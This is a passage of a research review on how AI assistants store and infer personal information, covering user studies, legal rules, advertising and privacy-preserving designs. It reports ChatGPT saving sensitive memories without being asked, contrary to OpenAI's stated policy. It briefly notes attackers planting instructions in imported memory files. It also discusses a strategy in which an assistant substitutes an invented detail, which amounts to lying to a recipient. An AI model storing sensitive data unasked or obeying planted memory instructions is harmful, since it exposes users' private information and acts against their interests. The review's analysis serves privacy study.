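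People accepted inferences when the evidence seemed relevant and the strength seemed right. One participant had never discussed national security with Day, but the model correctly inferred from his interest in strategy games, the risks of AI and law that it mattered to him. He was impressed that the model had chosen 5 out of 6 and had not portrayed him as overtly patriotic. Another laughed when the model used his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Others objected when the model assumed they did not value a subject because they had not mentioned it.

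Participants' approval is weak evidence that an inference is correct, because the model's explanations sometimes changed their minds. One participant had rated national security 5 out of 6 in the questionnaire. The model rated it 2 because he had never talked about it, and after reading this explanation he agreed that he did not think about it. Yun and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. The accuracy ratings in Monteiro and colleagues' study may have the same weakness, since participants saw each inference before judging it.

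Seventy per cent of the participants were not uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 85% worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. One participant would share emotions with an AI only if the data contained no name or other identifying details. Removing her name would make the chats harder to trace to her, but it would not stop a model from guessing other things about her, as Zaman and Garimella showed.

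### The controls people wanted

In the interviews with Monteiro and colleagues, people asked for several kinds of control:

- correcting or withdrawing an inference that is wrong
- keeping an accurate inference but restricting who can use it
- letting information expire when the task it was for is over
- approving each transfer to another company, and checking actions that a tool takes on their behalf
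- preventing the system from drawing a lasting conclusion from a single remark

A single on/off switch for memory cannot provide all of these. A user may want a chatbot to remember an interest in cycling for years, forget a friend's illness next week and never pass either on to an advertiser. But hundreds of inferences per person are too many to review one by one, and Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that constant requests for permission could become a burden.

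Correcting a chatbot's wrong guess also reduces the user's privacy, even when the user withholds the right answer. A user wrongly labelled an American man could ask the chatbot to delete the label without supplying a new one, but the request would still reveal that the label was wrong.

Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the messages behind each inference, which helped their participants tell a misunderstanding from a fabrication. Yun and colleagues propose showing the reasons against an inference as well as those for it, so that explanations are not too persuasive. For the participant who changed his mind about national security, the explanation could have included the fact that he had never discussed the subject, so his chats contained no evidence either way.

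## What deployed assistants store and what the law allows

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT itself had saved about its users. Eighty regular users requested copies of their data, as EU law entitles people to do, and donated them for research. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe, and almost three-quarters were men.

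ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool named "bio", which left a record in the chat log each time it ran. Dash and colleagues searched for these records and traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

| Finding | Reported share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved the memory unasked | 96% | Keyword search of the user's message |
| The memory contains personal data | 28% | Labels from GPT-4o |
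| It contains specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | Labels from GPT-4o |
| It contains psychological information | 52% | Labels from GPT-4o |
| It is grounded in what the user wrote | 84% | Word overlap |

The keyword search for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" found 84 requests. It would have missed "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and may have missed requests in other languages, since the listed terms are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in another language. It could also have counted "How can I save money?" as a request. These errors are unlikely to change the overall picture, because even if the search missed as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have saved 92% of the memories without being asked.

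The figures for personal data are less reliable. Two researchers labelled 100 memories by hand and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If those 100 resembled the full set, someone who applied neither label to any memory would have agreed with GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. The 28% figure is also low as a legal estimate. EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes "prefers short answers" when the note belongs to somebody's account, but the labels mostly picked out recognisable details such as names, jobs and social background. By this count, 91% of participants had personal data in their stored memories, and 35% had health information.

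"Psychological information" is a broad category that covers any reference to a mental state. GPT-4o's labels were more reliable here, matching the researchers' labels 93% of the time. Of these memories, 73% recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded an emotion. Some were still intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT for advice because doctors were hard to reach and the user had little money.

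The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories that ChatGPT wrote. The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory was 47%. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the history are a better guide. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the 9% may be correct, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

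A memory can also reflect the conversation accurately without being a lasting fact about the user. One memory rated as directly stated recorded that the user had restored a rule about dissolving parliament in a political model they were designing. This probably has no use outside that project.

### What OpenAI had promised

In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI's help pages still included this promise when Dash and colleagues checked them in January 2026. The pages also stated that ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked, so the 96% was within the policy.

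The sensitive memories are harder to reconcile with it. GPT-4o labelled about 144 of the 2,050 memories (7 per cent) as sensitive, but the search found only 84 requests to save anything. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories unasked. The labels are rough, but only a large error would bring this estimate to zero.

OpenAI's wording has since changed. The current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and says that ChatGPT may save details on its own. A second current page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Someone who read only the second page would not expect most of the entries that Dash and colleagues found.

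### From a list of notes to a running summary

Dash and colleagues studied saved memories, a list of short notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. OpenAI has since moved to a different system. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the list, and in June 2026 it introduced the version described in its *Dreaming*, in which a background process reads many conversations and keeps rewriting a broader account of the user. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over.

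This addresses a weakness of the old notes, which stayed the same while the user's life changed, but it also makes the stored information harder to inspect. The old list showed each memory as a separate item, whereas OpenAI says the new summary page is a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

Dash and colleagues' results therefore do not describe the current system, though one of their experiments suggests what broader collection might add. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory tool, then had these models write a memory for almost every message in the test, including messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Some of that rise comes from the choice of test messages, because the researchers had already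 removed most of those without personal data. The larger effect would come from the greater number of memories, since ChatGPT had saved one for only about 9% of messages.

### What the assistants draw on

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini combine similar kinds of user context.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, saved information, and connected Google services, including Photos, Workspace, Search and YouTube |
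| Viewing | A memory summary or list, and a "Sources" button under some answers | A page of saved information, and explanations of which connected sources an answer used |
| Correcting | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT in a chat | Edit the saved information |
| Switching off | Turn off memory, or start a temporary chat without personalisation | Separate settings for past chats, saved information and each connected service |

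Defaults differ by the source of the data. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini uses past chats unless the user opts out. Pickr's *Gemini gets personal (provided you use Google apps)* reports that connected services are off until the user turns them on, and Google describes the choice of services as optional. In April 2025, OpenAI told people who had "already opted out of memory" that ChatGPT would not use their past chats, which implies that memory was on for everyone else. In workspaces for hospitals and other regulated organisations, the new memory system is off by default.

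Claude also carries information from one chat to the next, according to Dash and colleagues, and Chen reported that it can connect to bank accounts, as ChatGPT can. *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, shows Meta AI adding details about a user to its memory without being asked.

### Why deleting something takes several steps

Suppose a user once told ChatGPT about a credit-card debt and now wants that information deleted. OpenAI says to delete the saved memory and the chat that first mentioned the debt, then remove the information from the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat can leave the memory in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the debt but deletes nothing. Turning memory off does not delete the chats, so ChatGPT may learn about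 the debt again if the user turns memory back on. For Gemini, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect any service that holds it.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It may also train models on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out in settings. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, deletion does not remove content that the company has already separated from the user's account for training.

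These controls provide some of what the participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted. Users can correct a wrong memory and often see which chat or file influenced an answer. It is harder to let an assistant use a memory for some purposes but not others. OpenAI's clearest control of this kind is a setting that stops past chats and memory from influencing advertisements but still allows their use in answers.

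### Records from a company's other services

A company that owns other services can give its assistant information from before the user's first chat. Google, for example, already holds users' search and viewing histories and needs only their permission to make them available to Gemini, which can also use their emails and photos if they allow it. ChatGPT can also use records from a service OpenAI doesn't own, such as Gmail, once the user connects it.

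The records can also complement one another, since Zaman and Garimella found that searches gave better clues to some attributes and chats to others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has records of friendships and interests that people might never mention to a chatbot.

With more records, a model can also make more mistakes about whom they describe. An inbox contains other people's plans, illnesses and tastes, which a model may mistake for the user's, as in PersonaMem-v2. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The memory system might infer that the user no longer has the allergy.

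### Moving memories between assistants

A new assistant could start with information about a user if it imported the memories that another assistant had saved. The data files that participants in Dash and colleagues' study received contained their saved memories, so users can already take this information out of the service that collected it.

Moving saved memories to another assistant makes it easier to leave a provider, but it also copies any errors. If ChatGPT has wrongly saved that a user likes Nirvana, the next assistant receives the claim without the conversation that would show where it came from. To erase the memory, the user then has to delete it from both services.

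An imported file can also be a security risk. Loomba and Leong point out that attackers have a reason to tamper with stored memories because stored memories affect later answers. Someone who imports a file without reading it could bring in an instruction that somebody else planted.

### How chats select advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would reach 31 European countries in late August, after eight other markets. Ads appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* excludes them from temporary chats and from accounts the company identifies as belonging to people under 18.

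Every ad can depend on the current conversation and on basic details such as the user's general location. If the user has personalised ads turned on, the system can also use past chats, memory, ChatGPT's own personalised answers, and the ads the user has hidden or clicked. OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence the answers and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, rather than chats or memories.

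OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, bar ads from conversations about politics, a user's own sensitive health problems, grief, loneliness, housing instability or serious financial hardship. A passing mention of one of these subjects does not necessarily rule out ads. The policies also prohibit ads for individual job and housing listings, debt settlement and political campaigns, but allow ads for personal loans from approved lenders in the United States.

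These rules would stop a lender from advertising in a conversation about missed rent. The placement rules cover the conversation in which an ad appears, but personalised ads can draw on earlier ones. OpenAI's help page does not state whether a past chat about missed rent could influence which ads the user sees in a later chat about furniture.

Advertising also brings new information into the company. OpenAI's European policy allows it to receive data from advertisers, including records of what people bought from them. A stand-alone chatbot company can therefore learn about purchases its users never mentioned.

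How people feel about this arrangement is unclear. Monteiro and colleagues asked about advertisers using inferences, but not about an AI company using inferences for advertising without sharing them.

In Europe, OpenAI relies on the user's consent for personalised ads. According to its help page, these ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users will see a prompt before personalised ads begin. People who decline still get ads based on the current chat, unless they pay for a higher plan or accept lower usage limits on the free plan.

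Google, by contrast, says that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads". BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* quotes this statement but advises readers to be sceptical of such assurances.

### Inferred memories under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits profiling, but a company needs a legal basis for it. The rules are stricter for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. Recommending a restaurant ordinarily does not fall under these stricter rules.

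OpenAI uses different legal bases for different kinds of personalisation. It treats following a user's written instructions as part of its contract with the user. It relies on legitimate interests to suggest topics the user might like, which requires it to weigh its own interests against the user's. The legal basis affects what users can refuse, as the table shows.

| Right | What it gives the user | Difficulty with inferred memories |
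|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the personal data that the company holds | A model can infer something afresh for each answer and store nothing |
| Correction | Inaccurate data put right | It is hard to prove that "does not care about money" is inaccurate |
| Objection | An absolute right to stop direct marketing, and a conditional right to stop processing based on legitimate interests | The right does not cover processing based on a contract |
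| Portability | Data that the user provided, in a form that another service can read | Regulators exclude conclusions that the company drew itself |

The rights of access and portability can cover different data from the same chat. A user who writes "I have a credit-card debt" has provided that information. If software infers from it that the user is "bad with money", the user can ask to see that label but may have no right to have it transferred. This makes portability less useful for assistant memory, because much of the value of a long-used assistant may lie in what it has inferred.

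Assistants keep most memories as text rather than in the model's weights, so the usual legal duties are easy to apply to these memories. Loomba and Leong, lawyers at an American firm, compare them to a conventional database of personal information, whose entries a company can look up, correct and delete. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, so a false memory is a legal problem as well as a cause of bad answers.

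The GDPR prohibits processing information that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. A contract or a legitimate interest is not normally enough. The most obvious exception for a chatbot is explicit consent, but a user who asks about insulin doses has not clearly agreed to let the company record that they have diabetes. OpenAI says in its policy that it may ask for consent in some circumstances.

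It is also unclear how indirectly information can reveal a sensitive trait and still be specially protected. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that publishing the name of someone's spouse could count as processing protected data, because the name indirectly revealed sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a memory that a user wants halal recipes might need as much protection as one that states the user's religion. But Zaman and Garimella showed that models can guess religion from ordinary chats and searches, so a rule protecting every text that supports such a guess would cover much of many people's chat histories. A company could avoid a rule limited to explicit statements by storing the recipe preference and letting the model infer the religion.

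### Rules in the United States

American law has no single equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends on the state and on who holds the data. California's privacy law is the most directly relevant to assistant memory. According to Loomba and Leong, it counts inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer as personal information, and it gives people a right to correct inaccurate data. A Californian can therefore challenge a stored inference such as "bad with money", even though they never wrote it themselves.

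In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The inquiry gathers information but does not set rules for what an assistant may remember.

Legal protection for health information depends on who holds it. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. OpenAI signs HIPAA agreements with healthcare customers, but these do not cover its newer memory system, and OpenAI tells the customers' staff not to enter patients' health information while using it. A patient who describes an illness to ChatGPT through an ordinary account generally has no HIPAA protection, and ChatGPT may store the information in its memory.

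## Tests of personalising while disclosing less

*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, August 2026) compared how personal answers were with how much privacy users lost, across 19 language models. Its benchmark has 150 synthetic users, each with 12 weeks of app records such as flight bookings, hotel stays and shop purchases. Each model received a user's complete records and an everyday question, such as what to do before boarding a plane.

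GPT-5.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for personalisation and, separately, for privacy. An answer lost privacy points if it labelled the user ("Your budget appears limited"), listed records irrelevant to the question, or lectured the user about past choices. Models that personalised less tended to score higher on privacy. But of the ten models that scored above 3 for personalisation, six also scored above 3 for privacy, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.83 for personalisation, slightly below Gemini Flash (3.90), whose privacy score was under 3.

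The privacy score measures what an answer reveals, not what the provider collects. All 19 models had the same 12 weeks of records, so even a perfect score would not mean the provider held less data. A tactful answer could also make users less aware of how much the provider has stored.

All 19 models in the benchmark personalised better, by 0.39 points on average, when Zhang and colleagues supplied only the records relevant to each question instead of the complete records. The improvement depended on the researchers having already picked out the right records, which they also used to write the scoring guide. When software searched for the 30 closest matches instead, Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.15 and Gemini Flash 3.13, well below their scores with the complete records.

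### Which details an answer needs

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how much individual details in a prompt contribute to the quality of the answer. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompt with and without that statement. A reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer, scored the answers.

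| What the user wanted | Detail removed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A task carried out | Social relationships | −14.25 |
| A task carried out | Health | +0.19 |
| A personal conversation | Health | −5.78 |
| A personal conversation | Social relationships | −2.07 |
| Analysis or reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| Information | Finances | +0.56 |

The same diagnosis can therefore matter in a request for support but make no difference to a request for analysis. This fits the decision-theory result that a cue is valuable only if it changes the answer. A filter that always deletes health information would barely affect some answers and make others much worse. The scores have no natural unit, and the gains of less than a point are probably too small to matter, but the difference between the large and small losses is clear.

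Replacing a detail with an invented one sometimes works better than deleting it. In personal conversations, an invented health detail scored 1.64 points higher than deletion, perhaps because the model could still respond with sympathy. An invented sum of money also helped with problem solving, since the model could show the right calculation using the wrong figure. But when the user wanted a task carried out, an invented health detail scored 14.04 points lower than deletion, because the model treated the false information as fact.

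Liu and colleagues also removed details in pairs. Some pairs overlapped, meaning that removing both details hurt the answer less than the combined harm from removing each one separately. For example, "I'm a student" already implies that the user spends time studying. They conclude that deleting only one of two overlapping details does not protect the deleted one. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the quality of answers, not what an attacker could infer.

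### Five designs and what each one sends

Researchers have tested four ways of sending a provider less information. A fifth idea, a profile that the user holds and shares between services, is still a proposal.

| Design | Who the user has to trust | What leaves the device | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rewriting | A model on the user's device | A rewritten question | Tested on real questions, mostly with invented sharing preferences |
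| Split writing | A model on the user's device | The question and the text of the answer | Tested with open models only |
| Small adapter | Whoever trains and runs the adapter | Nothing, if both happen on the device | Answer quality tested; privacy argued from the design |
| Noisy profile | Software on the user's device | The request, shared facts and randomised versions of withheld facts | Guarantee proved; quality and leakage tested |
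| User-held profile | The profile's host and every service the user admits | Whatever the user releases | Design |

### Rewriting the question on the device

Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2025), in *Controlling What You Share*, built a dataset called PEEP from 15,282 real chatbot questions that contain personal information. Each question comes with a plain-language instruction about which details to share. The researchers generated these instructions automatically, in most cases choosing at random, with equal odds, whether the user would share a given detail.

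Their system handles a question in four steps:

1. A small model on the user's device rewrites the question to leave out the details the user wants to withhold.
2. The same model checks the new version. If it finds a protected detail, it answers the question by itself and sends nothing.
3. Otherwise, the device sends the new version to a stronger remote model, here GPT-4o, which answers it.
4. The local model combines that answer with the original details.

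Another model judged whether the final answer was at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original question.

| Software on the device | As good as GPT-4o, working alone | As good as GPT-4o, with rewriting | Protected details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 44.3% | 52.9% | 8% |
| Llama 8B, trained for this job | 44.3% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Llama 70B | 60.0% | 66.6% | 12% |
| Presidio, a standard tool for removing identifiers | – | 51.0% | 39% |

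Training a small model for the task made it perform as well as one almost nine times its size, which few people could run at home. Still, 32% of the trained model's final answers were worse than GPT-4o's. When Ramírez and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with preferences from a survey of 43 people, the trained model again did better than Llama 70B on both quality and leakage.

The 6% is an average over individual details. If a question contains three protected details and each leaks independently, the chance that at least one leaks is about 17%. The system never leaked email addresses or credit card numbers, but it leaked religion 12% of the time, habits 10% and having children 9%. Such facts are often spread through a text, so software can't remove them by deleting a single word. For example, an email offering a refund shows that its writer sells something, even if the model rewrites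 it carefully.

In the researchers' worked example, a user who wants help with a dating profile asks the system not to reveal a love of the outdoors, but the rewritten question still includes the detail that the person enjoys "spending time outdoors".

Liu and colleagues trained a similar local model, Veilmind-4B, which keeps, removes or replaces each sensitive statement according to what the user wants. In the mode that favours quality, 86.8% of its answers were at least as good as answers to the original prompts. In the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the remote model. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the user gets a good answer "without ever exposing raw sensitive data to the remote server". One reason for the leaks is that Veilmind-4B detected only 72.7% of the sensitive statements.

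The two leakage rates are not comparable, because PEEP counts only details that the user asked to withhold, while the test of Veilmind-4B counts every sensitive statement. Both tests also cover only single questions, but over a year of chats a provider could piece together a fact from fragments that each looked harmless.

### Dividing the writing between two models

The method in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, called P³, keeps the user's profile on the device and lets a remote model do most of the writing. The remote model sees only the question and drafts ten tokens at a time. A small model on the device, which can read the profile, then checks each token. It compares the probability that it would itself give to the drafted token T with that of its own favourite, T*, and accepts the draft if

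P(T) / P(T*) ≥ 0.05

In an example with invented probabilities, a student asks how to cope with a failed exam, and the remote model drafts "stay positive". The profile shows that the student has taken on too many courses, so the local model gives "organised" a probability of 0.40 and "positive" 0.01. The ratio of 0.01 to 0.40 is 0.025, so the device replaces "positive" with "organised", discards the rest of the draft, and sends the corrected text back for the remote model to continue. On average, the local model wrote 9.2% of each answer.

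The researchers report that P³ achieves 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality of a system that sends the remote model the relevant parts of the profile. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a remote model with no personal information already achieves about 86% of that quality.

| Average score | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small local model with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
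| Remote model without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Remote model with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

With Qwen, P³ achieved 56% of the improvement that the profile makes possible, and with Gemma it achieved 43%. This is still a useful gain for somebody who would otherwise share nothing.

P³ cannot hide the question from the provider, which can still make inferences from it and from the answer. The answer adds little to what the question reveals. Given five options, the attacking model identified a user's attribute 55% of the time from the question alone and 58.5% of the time when it also saw P³'s answer. When it tried to pick out the user's profile from five similar ones, it succeeded 22.5% of the time with the question alone and 24% with P³'s answer as well, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers chose the other four profiles at random, the model identified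 the right person from the question alone almost every time.

The leakage may also be greater than the attack measured, because the attacking model saw only the finished answer. A real provider would know which of its drafted words the device rejected, and the pattern of corrections could reveal more about the profile than the final text does.

P³ isn't ready for use with the leading assistants. Their interfaces do not let software stop an answer after ten tokens, change a word and resume, so the researchers tested only open models. An average answer took 23.6 seconds, including 4.9 on the device.

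### Training an adapter on ten examples

A system that trains and runs an adapter entirely on the user's device does not need to send anything to a provider. The difficulty is that it has little data to train on, which LatentPersonal overcomes by first learning from many other people's data. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) tries to do without other people's data.

PRISP starts from a written description of the task, such as choosing a tag for a film. A separate network turns this description into a general low-rank adapter with matrices A and B. The method then inserts a small matrix C between them, so that the change to the model's weights is

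ΔW = BCA

C starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the user begins with the general adapter. Training on the user's ten most recent items adjusts B and C and leaves A fixed. Ten examples are more effective when there are fewer numbers to learn.

The researchers tested this on six LaMP tasks with Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. The scores below are averages of accuracy, rating errors and word overlap, and higher is better.

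| Method, with ten items per user | Average score |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.297 |
| Retrieval | 0.331 |
| Ordinary adapter for each user | 0.355 |
| PRISP | 0.378 |

PRISP scored 0.472 when it had users' full histories and other people's data for the general adapter, so limiting the data this much substantially worsens its performance. Compared with the unpersonalised model, PRISP did much better at tagging films and predicting product ratings, but slightly worse at writing paper titles and paraphrasing tweets.

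Park and colleagues say PRISP eliminates privacy risks, but they argue this from its design and did not try to extract information from a trained adapter. The design does remove one risk, since no user's adapter contains anything from another user, but others remain. A provider that trains the adapter on its own servers receives the ten items. An adapter trained on the device and later uploaded as a backup may carry private information, which is the objection Park and colleagues raise to methods that share adapters between users. Keeping everything on the device avoids both problems but limits the user to a small model, and the experiments do not compare that model's answers with those of a leading remote assistant.

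### Adding calibrated noise to a profile

Local differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from what a device sends. The device randomises the data before sending it, so the user does not have to trust the recipient. Let M be the randomising procedure, and let u and u′ be two possible versions of the user's private data. The procedure satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every set of outputs S,

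Pr[M(u) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(u′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. With a smaller budget, the two versions produce more similar outputs and are harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose a device reports whether its user has diabetes. It tells the truth with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A report of "yes" is three times as likely from someone with diabetes as from someone without, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 10% of users have diabetes, a "yes" raises the probability for this user to

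(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.25

The recipient learns something from the report but cannot be confident that it is true, and the user can plausibly deny it. However, a quarter of all reports are wrong, so they can improve answers less than accurate reports could.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, apply this idea to user profiles. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The device sends shared facts as they are and replaces each withheld fact with a category from a public list, such as a broad group of occupations. If s(v, y) is the similarity between the true value v and category y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of sending y is proportional to

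exp(εᵢ s(v, y) / 2)

where εᵢ is this fact's share of the total budget. Suppose "managers" has a similarity of 0.9 to the user's job and "clerical workers" 0.7. With a budget of 2 for this fact, the device is only 1.2 times as likely to send "managers". With a budget of 64, it is about 600 times as likely.

Sometimes a shared fact reveals a withheld one. One user shared the job title "cultural project manager" but withheld past internships in cultural projects. DP-BLOCK, a more elaborate version of the method, deals with this by also blurring the job title to "managers". This overrides some of the user's decisions to share. DP-BLOCK keeps 89% of shared facts intact, compared with 98% for the simpler version.

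Li and colleagues tested DP-BLOCK on 500 PEEP questions with total budgets from 2 to 8,192. Its free-text profiles revealed between 12% and 35% of the withheld facts, exactly or in substance. At the smallest budget, a rival method, DP-Fusion, revealed 9% and gave better answers than DP-BLOCK, but at the largest it revealed 73%.

In a comparison on 100 questions, a judging model rated answers based on DP-BLOCK's profiles almost the same as answers based on the originals. This may mean that the method preserves what matters, or that the profiles had little effect on these questions to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether answers used personal facts correctly. This matters because the noisy facts can be false. At a budget of 64, the simpler version turned the internships into "plant and machine operators" and DP-BLOCK turned them into "clerical support workers".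 The finding that invented details can do more damage than missing ones suggests that such errors would matter in a job application.

The formal guarantee is meaningful only for small budgets. With a budget of 2, a release can multiply the odds of a withheld fact by at most 7.4, enough to raise its probability from 10% to 45%. With a budget of 64, the limit is above 10²⁷, so the guarantee rules out nothing in practice. The largest budgets add hardly any noise, so the protection there probably comes from the coarse categories.

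Budgets also add up across releases, so ten fresh releases of the same facts with a budget of 2 each have a combined budget of 20. A device can avoid this by reusing its first release. The guarantee covers only what the release adds, but not what a provider can infer from the request or from the shared facts. In the experiments, an attacking model still recovered many withheld attributes through such inferences.

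### Saying only what the purpose requires

People also disclose more than they need to when a chatbot writes to someone else for them. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) define information sufficiency as the task of writing a reply that achieves the user's goal while revealing as little private information as possible. For example, a user with a job interview on Thursday might ask an assistant to request the day off. The assistant could omit the reason, give a vaguer one ("a professional appointment"), or substitute a different one that serves the same purpose ("a dental appointment").

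The researchers compared these strategies in 792 invented situations with seven models. A simulated recipient asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the private facts. An exact guess counted as 1 towards leakage, and a guess of the right category as 0.5. The combined score is usefulness × (1 − leakage). The figures are averages over the seven models.

| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
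|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 6.2 points |
| Omit the detail | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 8.3 points |
| Make it vaguer | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 11.8 points |
| Substitute another detail | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 3.9 points |

Vague answers did worst overall, partly because they narrowed down the possibilities and prompted more questions. Substitution had the best combined score because of its usefulness. Omitting the detail leaked less than substitution in all seven models, even after the follow-up questions, so omission is the better choice for someone who cares mainly about secrecy.

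The substituted detail is also a lie. Replies score higher if they do not look fabricated, and they lose no points for deceiving the recipient, who might be an employer or a landlord. The user could lose a job or a tenancy if the lie were discovered, and two follow-up questions are too few to show how often that would happen.

The experiment's method does not protect users from the assistant's provider either, because the model needs the private facts to hide them from the recipient. Users can apply the same principle to their own prompts, often without lying. A person with diabetes can ask for low-sugar recipes and leave out the diagnosis. The request is some evidence of diabetes, but many people without diabetes might ask for the same recipes.

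### A profile that the user holds

All these methods leave each service with its own partial view of the user. Under the proposed Human Context Protocol, people would instead own a store of their preferences and personal context, and let different AI services read selected parts of it. The protocol is only a design, so its likely benefits and risks have to be estimated from experiments on other systems.

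LUNAR suggests that combining sources could help. Some of its questions require records from several parts of life, such as a flight booking and a hotel stay. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the relevant records from only one of these areas, personalisation scores fell by 0.39 to 1.03 points. The test favours combined records because the scoring guide rewards answers for using all of them, but having context from only one platform is a real problem. A shared profile could also save people from answering the same questions for every new service, as a method like CAPE requires.

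Corrections would also be simpler if services consulted the user's store each time, because they would get the corrected version. Moving memories between commercial assistants copies every error. The advantage holds only if services do not keep their own copies. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* points out that once a provider has a profile in any readable form, it can query that profile without involving the user. Withdrawing permission stops a service from reading the store in future but cannot undo inferences it has already made.

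A single store also concentrates the risk, because somebody who broke into it could get health, financial and family details that would otherwise be spread over a dozen companies. The combined profile might support more accurate inferences than any one company's records. Services could also make broad access a condition of use, which would leave users with little choice about sharing a profile they own.

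A local model between the store and each service could release only what a request needs. PEEP shows that this is feasible for single questions, but that some protected details still get through. The model could also add noise, but if five services each received a separately noised release with a privacy budget of 2 and pooled their data, the combined budget would be 10. Giving all five the same release would avoid that, but an unusual set of answers could help them recognise that they were dealing with the same person.
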